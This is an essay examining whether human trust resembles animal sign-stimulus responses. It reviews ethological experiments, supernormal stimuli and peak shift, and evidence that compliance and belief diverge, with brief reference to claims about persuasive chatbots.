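# Whether Human Trust Works Like a Fixed Sign-Stimulus Response

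## The claim and the kinds of trust it could be about

Some writers on persuasion hold that human trust resembles an animal instinct, in that a simple cue triggers it whether or not the person giving the cue has earned that trust. The comparison comes from ethology, the study of how animals behave in their natural settings. Ethologists found that many animals respond to one feature of an object and largely ignore the rest. A gull chick begging for food pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and will also peck at a red spot on a stick. Ethologists call such a feature a sign stimulus, or releaser, and the stereotyped behaviour that follows it a fixed action pattern. An exaggerated fake can draw a stronger response than the real object. Birds have left their own eggs to sit on dummies so large that they could barely balance on them. Niko Tinbergen, the Dutch ethologist who ran many of these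 experiments, called such a fake a supernormal stimulus.

The claim is that a confident manner, a uniform or a fluent answer might trigger trust in people the way the red spot triggers pecking in the chick. If belief did work this way, anyone who could produce the cue could produce the belief, and a machine that produced a stronger version of the cue might override a person's judgement without offering a reason.

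### A strong form and a weak form

The claim has a strong form and a weak form, and the same author often holds both. The strong form is that certain cues trigger trust the way a red patch triggers a gull chick's pecking, and that whatever else the person knows makes little difference. The weak form is only that people use shortcuts to decide whom to believe, and that someone who knows the shortcuts can exploit them.

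The weak form is hard to dispute. A woman who believes a caller works for her bank because he can recite her account number is using a shortcut, which a thief who has the number can exploit. But the number probably wouldn't convince her if she had heard that morning that hackers had copied the bank's customer files, whereas under the strong form it still should.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini did much to popularise the comparison in *Influence*, where he likens fixed action patterns to tapes inside the animal. With a "click" the right tape starts, and with a "whirr" the behaviour rolls out. He writes that people have preprogrammed tapes too, which is the language of the strong form of the claim. Within a few pages, though, he describes the same human responses as bets. A shopper who knows nothing about turquoise and takes a high price as a sign of quality is making such a bet, and over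 a lifetime of purchases this may be the most rational approach open to her. Cialdini weakens the comparison further in an endnote, which O'Reilly reproduces on its page for the book. He says that automatic behaviour in humans tends to be learned rather than inborn, is more flexible than in other animals, and responds to a larger number of triggers.

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, extended the animal findings to modern life in her book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). Her main cases included junk food, pornography and television. Since 2025 several writers have applied the idea to chatbots. Punya Mishra, who writes on education and technology, suggested in March 2025 that generative AI chatbots may be the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet. Mishra and Warr (2025), in *Engineered for Attachment*, then applied Barrett's argument to AI companions, chatbots that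 companies design to act as friends or partners.

Other writers on AI stay closer to the weak form. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) traces trust in chatbots to mental shortcuts and social cues, such as assuming that a system that appears knowledgeable is correct. Maynard argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) that a chatbot's fluency and helpfulness are real but do not carry the information they would carry in a person. He calls them "honest non-signals". Mishra returned to the subject in *Honest Non-Signals* (2026), where he took up Maynard's version and left out supernormal stimuli.

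### One phone call, several kinds of trust

Both forms use the word "trust", which covers several things that do not always go together. Suppose a man phones a woman at work, says he is from her bank, and tells her that thieves are emptying her account and she must move the money to a new one within minutes. Something about him strikes her as wrong, but she moves the money anyway. Whether she trusted him depends on whether "trust" means doing what he asked or feeling that he was honest.

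Epistemic trust means accepting something as true because someone, or something, said it. The woman would have shown it if she had believed, on the caller's word, that thieves were in her account. If she had instead believed it because she had just noticed strange payments on her statement, that would not have been epistemic trust.

She did show compliance, which means doing what someone asks whether or not one believes what they say. She may think his story has only a one in five chance of being true, but also that refusing could cost her everything in the account, while obeying would mean a tedious afternoon of paperwork. On those estimates, obeying looks like the careful choice. Her mistake is underestimating what she could lose by obeying, which has little to do with how much she believes him.

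People do get into this position. Krebs on Security (2020), a site that reports on computer crime, describes a man it calls Mitch who temporarily lost money to callers posing as his bank. He thought the caller's odd manner might mean she was new or bad at her job, and allowed that she might be telling the truth. His girlfriend, listening beside him, told him that it sounded false. He went along with it anyway, and his bank reversed the wire transfer before it completed. The FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, describes a man who suspected a supposed travel agent and discussed his suspicions with friends, but still nearly lost money before the wire-transfer company's fraud controls caught the scam. The foundation guesses that he wanted the extra income and wanted to help someone who seemed to be in need, and neither motive requires much belief.

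*The psychology of scams*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes in-depth interviews with 20 victims of bank-transfer scams. The victims often questioned the scammer or tried to run checks, but once they believed the story, they found the fraud very hard to detect. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that fraud victims generally see through it. The sample is too small to show how often people pay while doubting and how often they pay because they are convinced. Many are probably somewhere in between, as Mitch was.

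Credulity is a tendency to accept claims more readily than the evidence for them or for their source warrants, whereas epistemic trust can be a single act. Calling someone credulous is also a criticism, which attributing epistemic trust to them is not. The criticism is that they accept more than the evidence supports, so being wrong is not enough to make someone credulous. If the caller knew the woman's last four payments and rang from what looked like the bank's own number, she might reasonably believe him even though what he said was false.

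Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust*, tried to measure these tendencies by giving a questionnaire to 500 adults in the United Kingdom and then to another 705. Participants rated, for example, how far they agreed that they are "easily persuaded", even of things they did not believe before (credulity), and that putting too much faith in what people say is likely to get you hurt (mistrust). The answers sorted into three correlated but distinct factors: trust, mistrust and credulity. Credulity therefore differs from a high level of trust, and Campbell and colleagues note that some clinical patients show a great deal of both credulity and mistrust.

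The evidence has limits. *Replicability or revision?*, a study of the German version of the questionnaire, points out that the original 18 items fitted the data poorly and that Campbell and colleagues had to modify the scale. The questionnaire also records how people describe themselves rather than what they do. And Campbell and colleagues define epistemic trust as openness that is selective and appropriate, which builds in approval. The plainer definition above does not, so believing a liar on his word still counts as trust.

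Liking is a favourable feeling towards someone or something. The woman might find her caller charming and doubt every word, or find a real bank official rude and believe him completely. Attachment is a lasting bond with a particular person or thing. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises an argument by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who gives four markers of attachment: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from the bond to get on with the rest of life. Nobody forms such a bond with a stranger in one phone call, so the bank example can't illustrate attachment.

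Conversations with chatbots last longer, and people can become attached to a chatbot without believing it is a kind of person. Users interviewed for *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) had formed deep attachments to chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Their attachment does not show whether they accepted what the chatbots told them about medicine or politics.

### When compliance rises and trust falls

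Phone scams are hard to interpret, partly because victims report their doubts afterwards, when it flatters them to have doubted. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* gives better evidence that compliance and trust can move in opposite directions. Its first experiment recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, the chooser, who had to pick one of two dice lotteries. Lottery A had plainly better prizes. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred it, and on average they would have paid about $30 for its prizes and about $10.50 for lottery B's.

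For most of the pairs, the researchers then gave the adviser a reason to mislead, because the adviser would win a roll of the dice only if the chooser took B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing, while the others had to keep quiet about it. The chooser read the advice along with the full list of prizes and chose while the adviser watched.

Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, 53% took it when they did not know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and 81% took it when the adviser had disclosed it. Disclosure lowered trust, in that choosers were less inclined to agree that the adviser had put their interests first. But they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort at the thought of refusing. Sah and her co-authors compare this to meeting a beggar in the street, where both people know what the beggar stands to gain and it feels slightly unkind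 to refuse face to face. In later experiments, the pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds afterwards.

The researchers measured trust by asking about the adviser's motives, which is not quite the same as asking whether the chooser believed the advice. The prizes were listed on the page, so choosers had to take little on the adviser's word. Of the choosers whose advisers had a conflict of interest, 57% picked B, but the group rated A as the more attractive lottery on average, which suggests that many were not persuaded. That average includes the choosers who picked A, so it doesn't show what each person who picked B thought. The stakes were only chocolate bars and gift cards. Even with these limits, a researcher who had recorded only the choices would have concluded that admitting a conflict of interest makes people trust an adviser more, when in fact it made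 them trust the adviser less.

Sah (2023) notes in *The paradox of disclosure* that disclosure can also raise trust, when people take it as a sign of expertise. A cue's effect on behavior is a poor guide to its effect on belief, in either direction.

Much of the dispute over the sign-stimulus comparison comes from treating these effects as one. Cialdini describes his subject as "a willingness to say yes without thinking first", which is compliance. In one of his opening examples, strangers let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier, which hardly requires them to believe anything. Readers who take the book as an account of how belief works are extending what he says about compliance to belief.

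Noba's *Persuasion*, a teaching module for psychology students, begins by distinguishing public compliance from private acceptance. It then explains persuasion through fixed action patterns, using a campus bake sale as evidence. Two of 30 passers-by bought something when the cakes were simply on display, compared with 12 of 30 when the sellers asked them to buy a cookie "for a good cause" and 11 of 30 when the cause was a charity the researchers had made up. Nobody in the last group asked what the charity did. These purchases don't show whether the buyers believed in the charity or just wanted a cookie. The module later names likability as one of three sources of trust, which makes it even harder to tell liking, believing and buying apart.

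Mishra's March 2025 essay shifts from belief to attachment. He argues that belief is automatic and disbelief takes effort, which is a claim about accepting things as true. When he turns to chatbots, however, he describes endless patience, perfect attentiveness, and users who keep coming back. These might well produce affection, but further evidence would be needed to show that they make a false statement easier to believe.

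That evidence could exist. People may more readily believe those they like, and someone attached to a chatbot will at least spend more time with its answers. But these are causal claims, and each needs its own test. Some harms hardly depend on belief. A bank customer who pays a thief despite doubting him loses as much money as one who pays in full confidence. The claim that AI could override people's ability to judge what is true, however, is about belief, so sales, donations, warm ratings and hours of conversation do not establish it by themselves.

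The strong form relies on a comparison with animals, so it matters what ethologists meant by a sign stimulus and a fixed action pattern, and how mechanical the responses they observed were. It also matters why exaggerating a feature strengthens a response, and whether this happens only with instincts. For people, the questions are which cues raise belief and which raise only compliance or liking, whether people accept what they hear until something prompts them to doubt it, and how learning, reflection and institutions can change the response. It is also a question whether people are generally hard to fool, as some psychologists think, and whether studies of persuasive chatbots and AI companions measure belief. The final questions are whether each premise holds in the argument that leads from dummy eggs to machines that overpower human judgement, and how much of the comparison is left if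 only some do.

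## Sign stimuli and fixed action patterns in animals

Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology in the 1930s. They wanted to explain how an animal can respond properly to a mate, a rival or an egg the first time it encounters one. Their explanation had three parts: a feature outside the animal that triggers the behaviour, a mechanism in its nervous system that responds to the feature, and the movement that follows.

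Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, used the term "sign stimuli" for the few parts of a situation that trigger an animal's innate behaviour. The animal may see the other parts, but they don't affect what it does. A pike will hunt a shiny, silvery object pulled through the water, and gulls will sit on rounded objects of almost any colour and a wide range of sizes. Because different responses in the same animal depend on different sign stimuli, Tinbergen inferred that each response has its own "innate releasing mechanism" in the central nervous system, which only particular stimuli can trigger. He based this on behaviour and had not found such a mechanism in a brain.

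Lorenz used the word "releaser" more narrowly than many later writers do. He reserved it for structures and movements that evolved only to signal to other members of the species, such as a robin's red breast. A goose egg has sign stimuli but is not a releaser in this sense, because its shape did not evolve as a signal to the goose.

Tinbergen held that only innate behaviour depends on sign stimuli, and that many learned responses, perhaps all, depend on a different kind of stimulus situation. On that definition, a shopper who has learned to take a high price as a sign of quality is not responding to a sign stimulus. That is a weak reason to dismiss the comparison with people, though, because a learned response could still be as mechanical as an innate one.

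### The goose and her egg

The classic fixed action pattern is the way a greylag goose retrieves an egg. When an egg rolls out of her nest, she looks at it, stretches her neck over it and pulls it back with the underside of her bill. If someone takes the egg away once she has started, she keeps pulling as though it were still there. Lorenz and Tinbergen described egg-rolling in a joint article in 1938, according to Dewey's online psychology textbook (2007). Lorenz held that such a sequence is typical of the species, is not learned, and runs to completion once it has begun.

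Only part of the goose's egg-rolling is fixed. While she has a real egg under her bill, she also moves the bill from side to side to keep the egg from slipping away, and these movements stop when the egg is gone. Lorenz and Tinbergen therefore distinguished a fixed pull from a steering movement that needs the egg to guide it. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* describes Lorenz as analysing behaviour into sequences of innate and learned components, so he was not claiming that everything a goose does is fixed.

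An animal's readiness to respond also varies. If it has not performed one of these patterns for a long time, a weaker stimulus can trigger the pattern, and eventually the animal may perform it with no stimulus at all. Male ring doves isolated from other ring doves will court a pigeon, then a human hand, and finally an empty box.

### The red spot on the gull's bill

The textbook example of a sign stimulus is the red patch on the lower half of a herring gull's yellow bill. Tinbergen credits an early test of it to the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe, who showed newborn chicks two stuffed gull heads. Goethe had painted the red patch on one of them yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks from an incubator, which had never seen a parent, preferred the red patch as well. Goethe also noticed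 chicks pecking at cherries and the red rubber soles of shoes.

The earlier test used only four chicks and compared only red with yellow. Tinbergen extended it with cardboard heads and published a full account with A. C. Perdeck in 1950. In the central experiment, the heads had yellow bills, some plain and some with a patch that varied in colour and position. The researchers presented the heads to young chicks and counted the pecks. They concluded that red draws the most pecks, and later books repeated this.

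In Tinbergen's first data, which he reported in a Dutch magazine in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later blamed his procedure. He had shown the red-patched head more often than any other, which could have made the chicks lose interest in it, so he adjusted the figures to allow for this.

Decades later, Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, where Tinbergen had once been a professor, found the discrepancy in papers that Tinbergen had left behind. In a 2009 essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's successive accounts of the experiment drifted from the data. They came to differ from the original on when and how he had done the experiment, and on what he had found. Tinbergen eventually left out the adjustment and described the experiment as if he had shown every head equally often, which he had never done. One explanation that ten Cate considers is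 expectancy bias, in which researchers' expectations influence what they record or report.

Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) then repeated the work in *Tinbergen revisited*, using replicas of the original heads in two experiments. When they showed the red-patched head more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done, red was again not the favourite. When they showed all the heads equally often, red came first and the ranking of the others stayed the same. Showing the red-patched head more often had disproportionately reduced the chicks' interest in it.

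Tinbergen's guess was good, although his later descriptions of the experiment were false. The chicks do prefer red, but the preference weakens with repetition, and it weakened enough to change which colour came first. Even the standard example of a fixed response therefore depends on the animal's recent experience.

Other experiments support parts of the classic account. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson let chicks walk towards one of two lit panels. In their first experiment, which paired red with green, the chicks chose red in 69% to 81% of trials at each of four brightness levels. Their response to green depended much more on brightness. Green's share fell from 31% to 6% when the researchers dimmed it by one step, and returned to 31% when they dimmed it further. Red therefore attracts chicks despite large changes in brightness.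 This attraction is also less specific than the lock-and-key picture implies, because it occurred when the chicks were not begging for food. They approached the panels much as they might approach a parent or run for cover.

In a related bird, the parents' natural bill is not the best stimulus. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns*, found that tern chicks pecked more at a red bill with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red bill their parents have in the breeding season.

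The American ethologist Jack Hailman studied a different gull. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, he concluded that the chicks responded mainly to the bill, and he found that they pecked at a cock's head at a rate not significantly below their rate for his standard gull model. This fits Tinbergen's account well, but Hailman's later work on how the response develops fits it less well. Newly hatched chicks aim badly, and their aim improves over the following days, partly through practice. At first they peck about as readily at a model of another species' head as at a model of their own parent's, but they become choosier after their parents have fed them for about a week.

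### The hawk that was also a goose

In the spring of 1937, Lorenz and Tinbergen pulled cardboard shapes along a rope above young geese, ducks and turkeys at Lorenz's house in Altenberg, Austria. Burkhardt (2008) describes their best-known dummy in *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts*, a history of how such findings spread. Its wings were close to one end, so it looked like a hawk with a short neck and a long tail when pulled one way, and like a goose when pulled the other. Young turkeys gave more alarm calls when the short end led. The two men concluded that natural selection had equipped the turkeys to fear the shape of a bird of prey.

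The geese and ducks did not make this distinction. Yet in 1948 Tinbergen wrote that "many birds" flee from a short-necked shape, though he cited other people's work as well as his own.

In 1955, three American psychologists tried the experiment on white leghorn chickens and found no effect of shape. Tinbergen replied that nobody can disprove a fact about one species by testing another, and that domestic birds often behave differently from wild ones. His reply was fair, but Burkhardt reports that when Wolfgang Schleidt, a student of Lorenz's, went back to turkeys in 1961, he found that they responded to the speed of the object and not to its particular shape.

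Schleidt attributed the original result to selective habituation, in which an animal gradually stops responding to harmless things it sees often. On this account, a young turkey is at first alarmed by almost anything that passes overhead. It soon stops reacting to shapes it sees every day but remains wary of rare ones. Geese and ducks are common overhead and hawks are not, so the bird comes to fear hawks without being born with any picture of one. Lorenz kept many geese and ducks, so his turkeys had presumably become used to long-necked shapes. Schleidt also tested five turkeys raised indoors in a windowless room, and they showed no inborn fear of the hawk shape in particular. The sample was small, but the result agrees with his other work. *The hawk/goose story* (Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter, 2011) returned to the original experiments and the role of habituation half a century later.

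The pictures spread faster than the correction. Burkhardt notes that the silhouettes appeared on the covers of two important textbooks, in 1966 and 1967. The Smithsonian's museum shop later sold hawk-shaped stickers meant to keep songbirds from flying into windows. Schleidt told Burkhardt that there was no evidence that the stickers work.

### How innate, and how fixed

Tinbergen's evidence that a response was innate usually came from raising an animal alone. He found that a male stickleback (a small fish) that had never seen another stickleback responded to models of rivals and females just as other males did. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning. Raising a fish alone shows that it can develop the response without seeing other sticklebacks, but not that experience played no part, because the fish has still spent its life swimming, feeding and seeing things.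 Lehrman thought the useful question was what exactly the experimenter had isolated the animal from.

One of his examples was the chick embryo, whose head moves with its heartbeat long before the chick can peck. If such movements help shape pecking, then a chick can peck without being taught and its pecking can still depend on earlier experience. *Ethology* (1964), a review of these disputes written a decade later, says that Lorenz had given many readers the impression that all behaviour was either innate or learned, never both.

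Lehrman's argument concerns where a response comes from. It leaves open how rigid the response is once the animal has it, since a habit that began in the egg might be impossible to change by adulthood. Researchers who measured the movements challenged the idea that they were rigid. George Barlow, an American ethologist who worked on fish, proposed replacing "fixed action pattern" with "modal action pattern". The mode is the most common value in a set of measurements, and Barlow argued that each performance varies around a typical form. An observer can still recognise a courtship display or an egg retrieval, but two performances by the same animal need not match. Schleidt asked in the title of a 1974 paper how fixed the fixed action pattern was.

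### The turkey and the polecat

Early in *Influence*, Cialdini tells a story about a mother turkey. When an experimenter pulled a stuffed polecat, a natural enemy, towards her on a string, she attacked it. When the same polecat carried a recorder playing the "cheep-cheep" of turkey chicks, she gathered it underneath her. When the recorder was switched off, she attacked the polecat again. Cialdini took the story from a 1974 book by the animal behaviourist M. W. Fox.

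The main research behind it is real. Around 1960, Schleidt and two colleagues deafened turkey hens, and the hens killed their own chicks after they hatched. Evidently a hen treats a small moving thing in her nest as an intruder unless she hears it cheep. The study shows that the sound is needed to prevent an attack, at least in such hens. Only the polecat demonstration suggests that the sound is enough to bring out maternal care, and people generally retell it as a single striking scene without saying how many hens behaved this way or whether they had raised chicks before.

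Even if it is accurate in every detail, the turkey scene is a poor match for Cialdini's image of a tape that starts and plays to the end. The goose does something like this when she keeps making the retrieving motion after the egg is gone. The turkey is easy to fool, but her care lasts only as long as the cheeping, so she is following the cue from moment to moment rather than completing a sequence she cannot stop.

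### Five tests

Tinbergen's argument that a result from leghorn chickens cannot refute a claim about turkeys also implies that a result from turkeys cannot establish a claim about bank customers. Burkhardt reports that Tinbergen thought ethology's way of examining a species had more to offer the study of human behaviour than its facts about other species. The animal work is therefore useful here as a source of questions to ask about a response.

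The classic account of fixed action patterns implies five claims that can be tested in human trust. A single cue is enough to trigger the response, because the animal ignores other features. The response is largely independent of both context and experience. Contrary information does not seem to stop it, since a goose retrieving an egg continues the pulling motion after the egg is removed. Finally, an exaggerated cue can produce a stronger response than a natural one, as when oversized eggs drew more brooding than real ones. Each test needs a possible result that would count against fixedness as well as one that would count for it.

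| Test | Counts for fixedness | Counts against fixedness |
|---|---|---|
| A single cue suffices | A crude dummy with only the cue draws the full response | The response needs several features together |
| Context matters little | The response is the same in different places, company and moods | The response disappears or reverses when the setting changes |
| Experience matters little | Inexperienced animals respond fully, and later experience changes little | The response needs practice, or it fades or narrows with exposure |
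| Contrary information does not stop the response | The animal continues although it can perceive that something is wrong | A conflicting sight or sound halts the response |
| Exaggerating the cue strengthens it | More of the cue than nature provides draws a stronger response | The response peaks at the natural level |

Few animal responses get the same result on every test. A robin defending its territory clearly passes the single-cue test, because it will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. The cichlid fish *Astatotilapia* needs several cues. Tinbergen reports that a male will fight a crude dummy only if it is flattened from side to side, glossy silver or blue, and spotted.

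Male sticklebacks respond to a simple cue, but their response varies with context. They attack models with red bellies much more intensely than realistic models without red. A male attacks a red belly on his own territory but flees from it elsewhere. His response also depends on the model's posture. Researchers could get a male to fight a model by presenting it head down, and to lead the same model to his nest by presenting it head up.

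A response can appear without learning and still change with experience. A male cichlid raised alone would court a silvery ball, whereas males raised normally would not court any model, however accurate. The isolated male seems to have needed only a simple cue, and living with other fish had evidently made the other males more selective.

Responses to sign stimuli differ in how easily contrary information overrides them, as two birds show. In the flicker, an American woodpecker, the male has a black "moustache" and the female does not. When a researcher glued black feathers onto a female's face, her own mate attacked her vigorously, and he accepted her again once the feathers came off. In shell parakeets (budgerigars), the patch above the bill is blue in males and brown in females, and males attack unfamiliar females whose patches are painted blue. But a male recognises his own mate as soon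 as he hears her voice, even if her patch is painted.

Nobody has established that either of these responses is innate, and the researcher who glued on the moustache believed that flickers learn theirs. If he was right, a learned response can be rigid enough to make a bird attack his own mate. So although Cialdini concedes that people mostly learn their automatic responses, those responses may or may not be flexible. The other tests are needed to settle that, and a response that passes one of them may still fail the rest. For example, someone might trust a stranger because of a uniform alone, but stop as soon as a colleague said the uniform was hired.

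## Supernormal stimuli and why exaggeration works

Changing a natural object usually weakens an animal's response to it, but a supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved or was learned. If a chick pecks at a painted stick as often as at its parent's bill, the stick is a good dummy, but it is supernormal only if the chick pecks at it more often.

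### The striped rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck's herring gull chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip, though it looked very little like a gull. They did not test this preference statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009) later did so with a related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so that none had seen a parent, and showed them a striped rod 3 millimetres thick and a card model of a gull's head in profile. In 30 seconds, they pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times and at the head 17.1 times.

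Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that a newly hatched chick sees its parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith therefore included a model of the head seen from below. The chicks pecked at it 16.2 times, no more than at the profile, so this gives their suggestion little support.

To find out which features of the rod mattered, she gave 22 chicks a set of model heads, each with one of those features added. The ordinary head drew 10.4 pecks. Making the bill thin or twice as long barely changed this (10.5 and 11.1). A red bill drew 13.9 pecks, a bill with three white stripes drew 17.1, and the rod itself drew 20.9. The gains from the four changes add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.5 over the ordinary head.

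The rod's white stripes were its most effective feature, but a gull's bill has no such stripes to enlarge. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the stripes added contrast, which could still count as exaggeration. However, the chicks may have mistaken the rod for food, since worms, insect larvae and small fish can be long, reddish and ringed. Conover and Miller reached that conclusion in 1981, reporting that gull chicks called out to model heads but stayed relatively quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Ross-Smith found some support for this, because her chicks preferred food that shared the rod's stripes, colour and thinness. She could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system. If Conover and Miller are right, the rod resembles an exaggerated worm more than an exaggerated parent.

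In another experiment with 22 chicks, however, the rod did not draw significantly more pecks than the ordinary head (22.0 versus 20.1). The chicks pecked a lot at almost everything they were shown. Ross-Smith suggests that pecking reaches a maximum once a model has several of the rod's features, but this doesn't explain why the chicks pecked so much at the ordinary head, which had none of them.

Making a rod thinner draws more pecks only up to a point. Ross-Smith showed 54 chicks striped rods of seven thicknesses, and those of 3 and 4.5 millimetres drew the most pecks, about 18.6 each. A 12-millimetre rod drew 15.7 pecks and a 1-millimetre rod only 13.3. Chicks may have trouble seeing or hitting something so narrow.

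### The oversized egg

The other famous case is gulls' preference for giant eggs. Gerard Baerends, a Dutch biologist who had studied under Tinbergen, decorated about 200 fake eggs and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls would not retrieve flat dummies and did not much like square ones, but they were extremely eager to retrieve a big one with rounded corners.

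A gull might retrieve a giant egg only because she accepts anything roughly egg-shaped, so an experimenter has to offer her a choice to show that she prefers it. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, describes how Baerends and his colleague R. H. Drent did this with pairs of dummy eggs, in work that covered twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974.

Choice tests complicate the Groningen account's claim that colour hardly interests the gulls. Ghirlanda and Enquist report in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that when Baerends and Drent put two grey dummies on the rim of the nest, the gulls consistently chose the lighter one. However, the gulls did not reliably prefer a white dummy to darker ones.

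In one study of fish, the larger stimulus was a real animal. *Mate choice and the supernormality effect in female sticklebacks* describes work by Moodie on two neighbouring populations in the Queen Charlotte Islands, off western Canada. Males averaged 51 millimetres in one population and 80 in the other, and females from the population with smaller males preferred the larger males to their own. Preferring a supernormal stimulus need not be a mistake or harm the animal, since a bigger male may be a better mate.

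### Preferences for things that nature never supplied

One explanation of supernormal responses, which goes back to Staddon's *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975), is that natural selection had no chance to remove a preference for extreme values because the animals never met any. Suppose that the larger of two eggs is usually the healthier one. A gull that prefers larger eggs will then do slightly better than a gull with no preference. An upper limit on that preference would give no further advantage, because no egg in the colony is big enough for the limit to matter. A gull without the limit will therefore also prefer a giant egg when a biologist presents one.

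*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource*, a study of a cichlid fish that lives in empty snail shells, states that a supernormal preference can evolve if, in realistic conditions, the benefit of preferring slightly exaggerated things outweighs the harm of choosing things that are too exaggerated. The researchers offered the fish printed shells with features up to three standard deviations above the average, and the fish most often preferred the most extreme shells. Such shells could exist in the wild but are rarely available, so a fish would seldom be able to act on the preference there. The experiment did not test shells beyond the plausible range, so it did not establish how the fish would respond to a truly unnatural one.

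Some preferences are harder to explain this way. Least auklets are small seabirds whose males have no crest, but Ross-Smith cites an experiment in which females preferred males with crests like those of related species. Females could hardly have acquired this preference by choosing between larger and smaller crests if their own males had none. The preference may instead be a by-product of how the birds' senses work, or a leftover from some other use, such as finding food.

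### Peak shift

The second explanation relies on learning and does not require the particular preference to have evolved. If an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, it often responds most to a third stimulus that lies beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. H. M. Hanson reported it in 1959 in pigeons trained with coloured lights, and found that the shift was larger when the two colours were harder to tell apart.

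The American psychologist Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937. Reward makes an animal more inclined to respond to the rewarded stimulus and, to a lesser degree, to similar stimuli. Lack of reward makes it less inclined to respond to the unrewarded stimulus and to similar ones. The animal's response to a new stimulus is the first tendency minus the second. Livesey and McLaren (2009) regard this as explaining in principle why peak shift should occur, and note that later models built on the same idea fit some data very accurately.

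A small calculation shows how the subtraction moves the peak. Suppose a bird gets grain for pecking at a disc 10 centimetres wide and nothing for pecking at one 8 centimetres wide. Let s be the width of a new disc and R(s) the strength of the bird's response to it:

R(s) = exp(−(s − 10)²/8) − 0.5 · exp(−(s − 8)²/8)

The first term is a bell curve centred on the rewarded width, and the second is a bell curve half as high, centred on the unrewarded width. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes pigeons' peak shift in much the same way, with one positive and one negative bell curve. The numbers are only illustrative.

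| Width of disc (s) | Pull from the rewarded disc | Amount subtracted | Response R(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10.6 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

(The response column comes from unrounded values.)

The response peaks near 10.6 centimetres, although the bird has never received grain for pecking at a disc of that width. A bell curve is nearly flat at the top, so moving from 10 to 10.6 reduces the pull from the rewarded disc by only 0.04, while the amount subtracted because of the unrewarded disc falls by about 0.09. If the unrewarded disc is 6 centimetres wide instead of 8, the peak moves back to about 10.2, which fits Hanson's finding that easier distinctions produce smaller shifts.

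In this example, any disc between 10 and about 11.2 centimetres wide draws a stronger response than the rewarded one. Discs wider than that draw a weaker response than the rewarded one, and at 14 centimetres the bird hardly responds. Exaggeration helps only within a range, so the success of a small exaggeration is no reason to expect a much larger one to work even better.

The range over which exaggeration strengthens a response depends on what the experimenter varies. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. Changing the wavelength of a light redistributes a roughly constant amount of stimulation among the receptors in the eye. With changes like this, the stimulus that draws the strongest response is close to the familiar one, and the response to it is not much stronger.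 Making a light brighter or a sound louder increases total stimulation, and the response then often keeps rising, so some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one.

Ghirlanda and Enquist's geometrical model suggests why exaggeration works. Suppose an eye has two receptors, each of which light can activate to a level between 0 and 1. The model compares a new light with a remembered one by multiplying their activations at each receptor and adding the results. A remembered light that activates both receptors at 0.5 scores 0.5 against itself, but a brighter light that activates both at 0.8 scores 0.8 against it. By this measure, the brighter light matches the memory better than the original does. The score has an upper limit because no receptor's activation can exceed 1.

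The direction of the effect can be learned too. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite an experiment by Huff and colleagues in which one group of rats learned to respond to a 78-decibel noise but not an 87-decibel one, while another group learned the reverse. In both groups the response rose from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, so the first group responded more as the noise got quieter. An inborn preference for quiet or loud noises would not explain why the groups differed.

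In their review, Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and the responses that ethologists call supernormal. A supernormal response therefore does not prove an instinct. If people trusted an unusually confident speaker more than an ordinarily confident one, they could have learned to do so from years of dealing with both informed and uninformed speakers.

A change in instructions can also eliminate peak shift in people. In *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, people who learned to respond to lines at a certain angle showed the shift, but a separate group told to treat the same lines as clock hands did not. Group averages can mislead as well. In experiments with hues, some participants worked out a rule like "the greener, the more likely", and others one like "only this shade". Averaging the two groups produced a shifted peak that neither group showed.

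### Exaggeration, mimicry and mismatch

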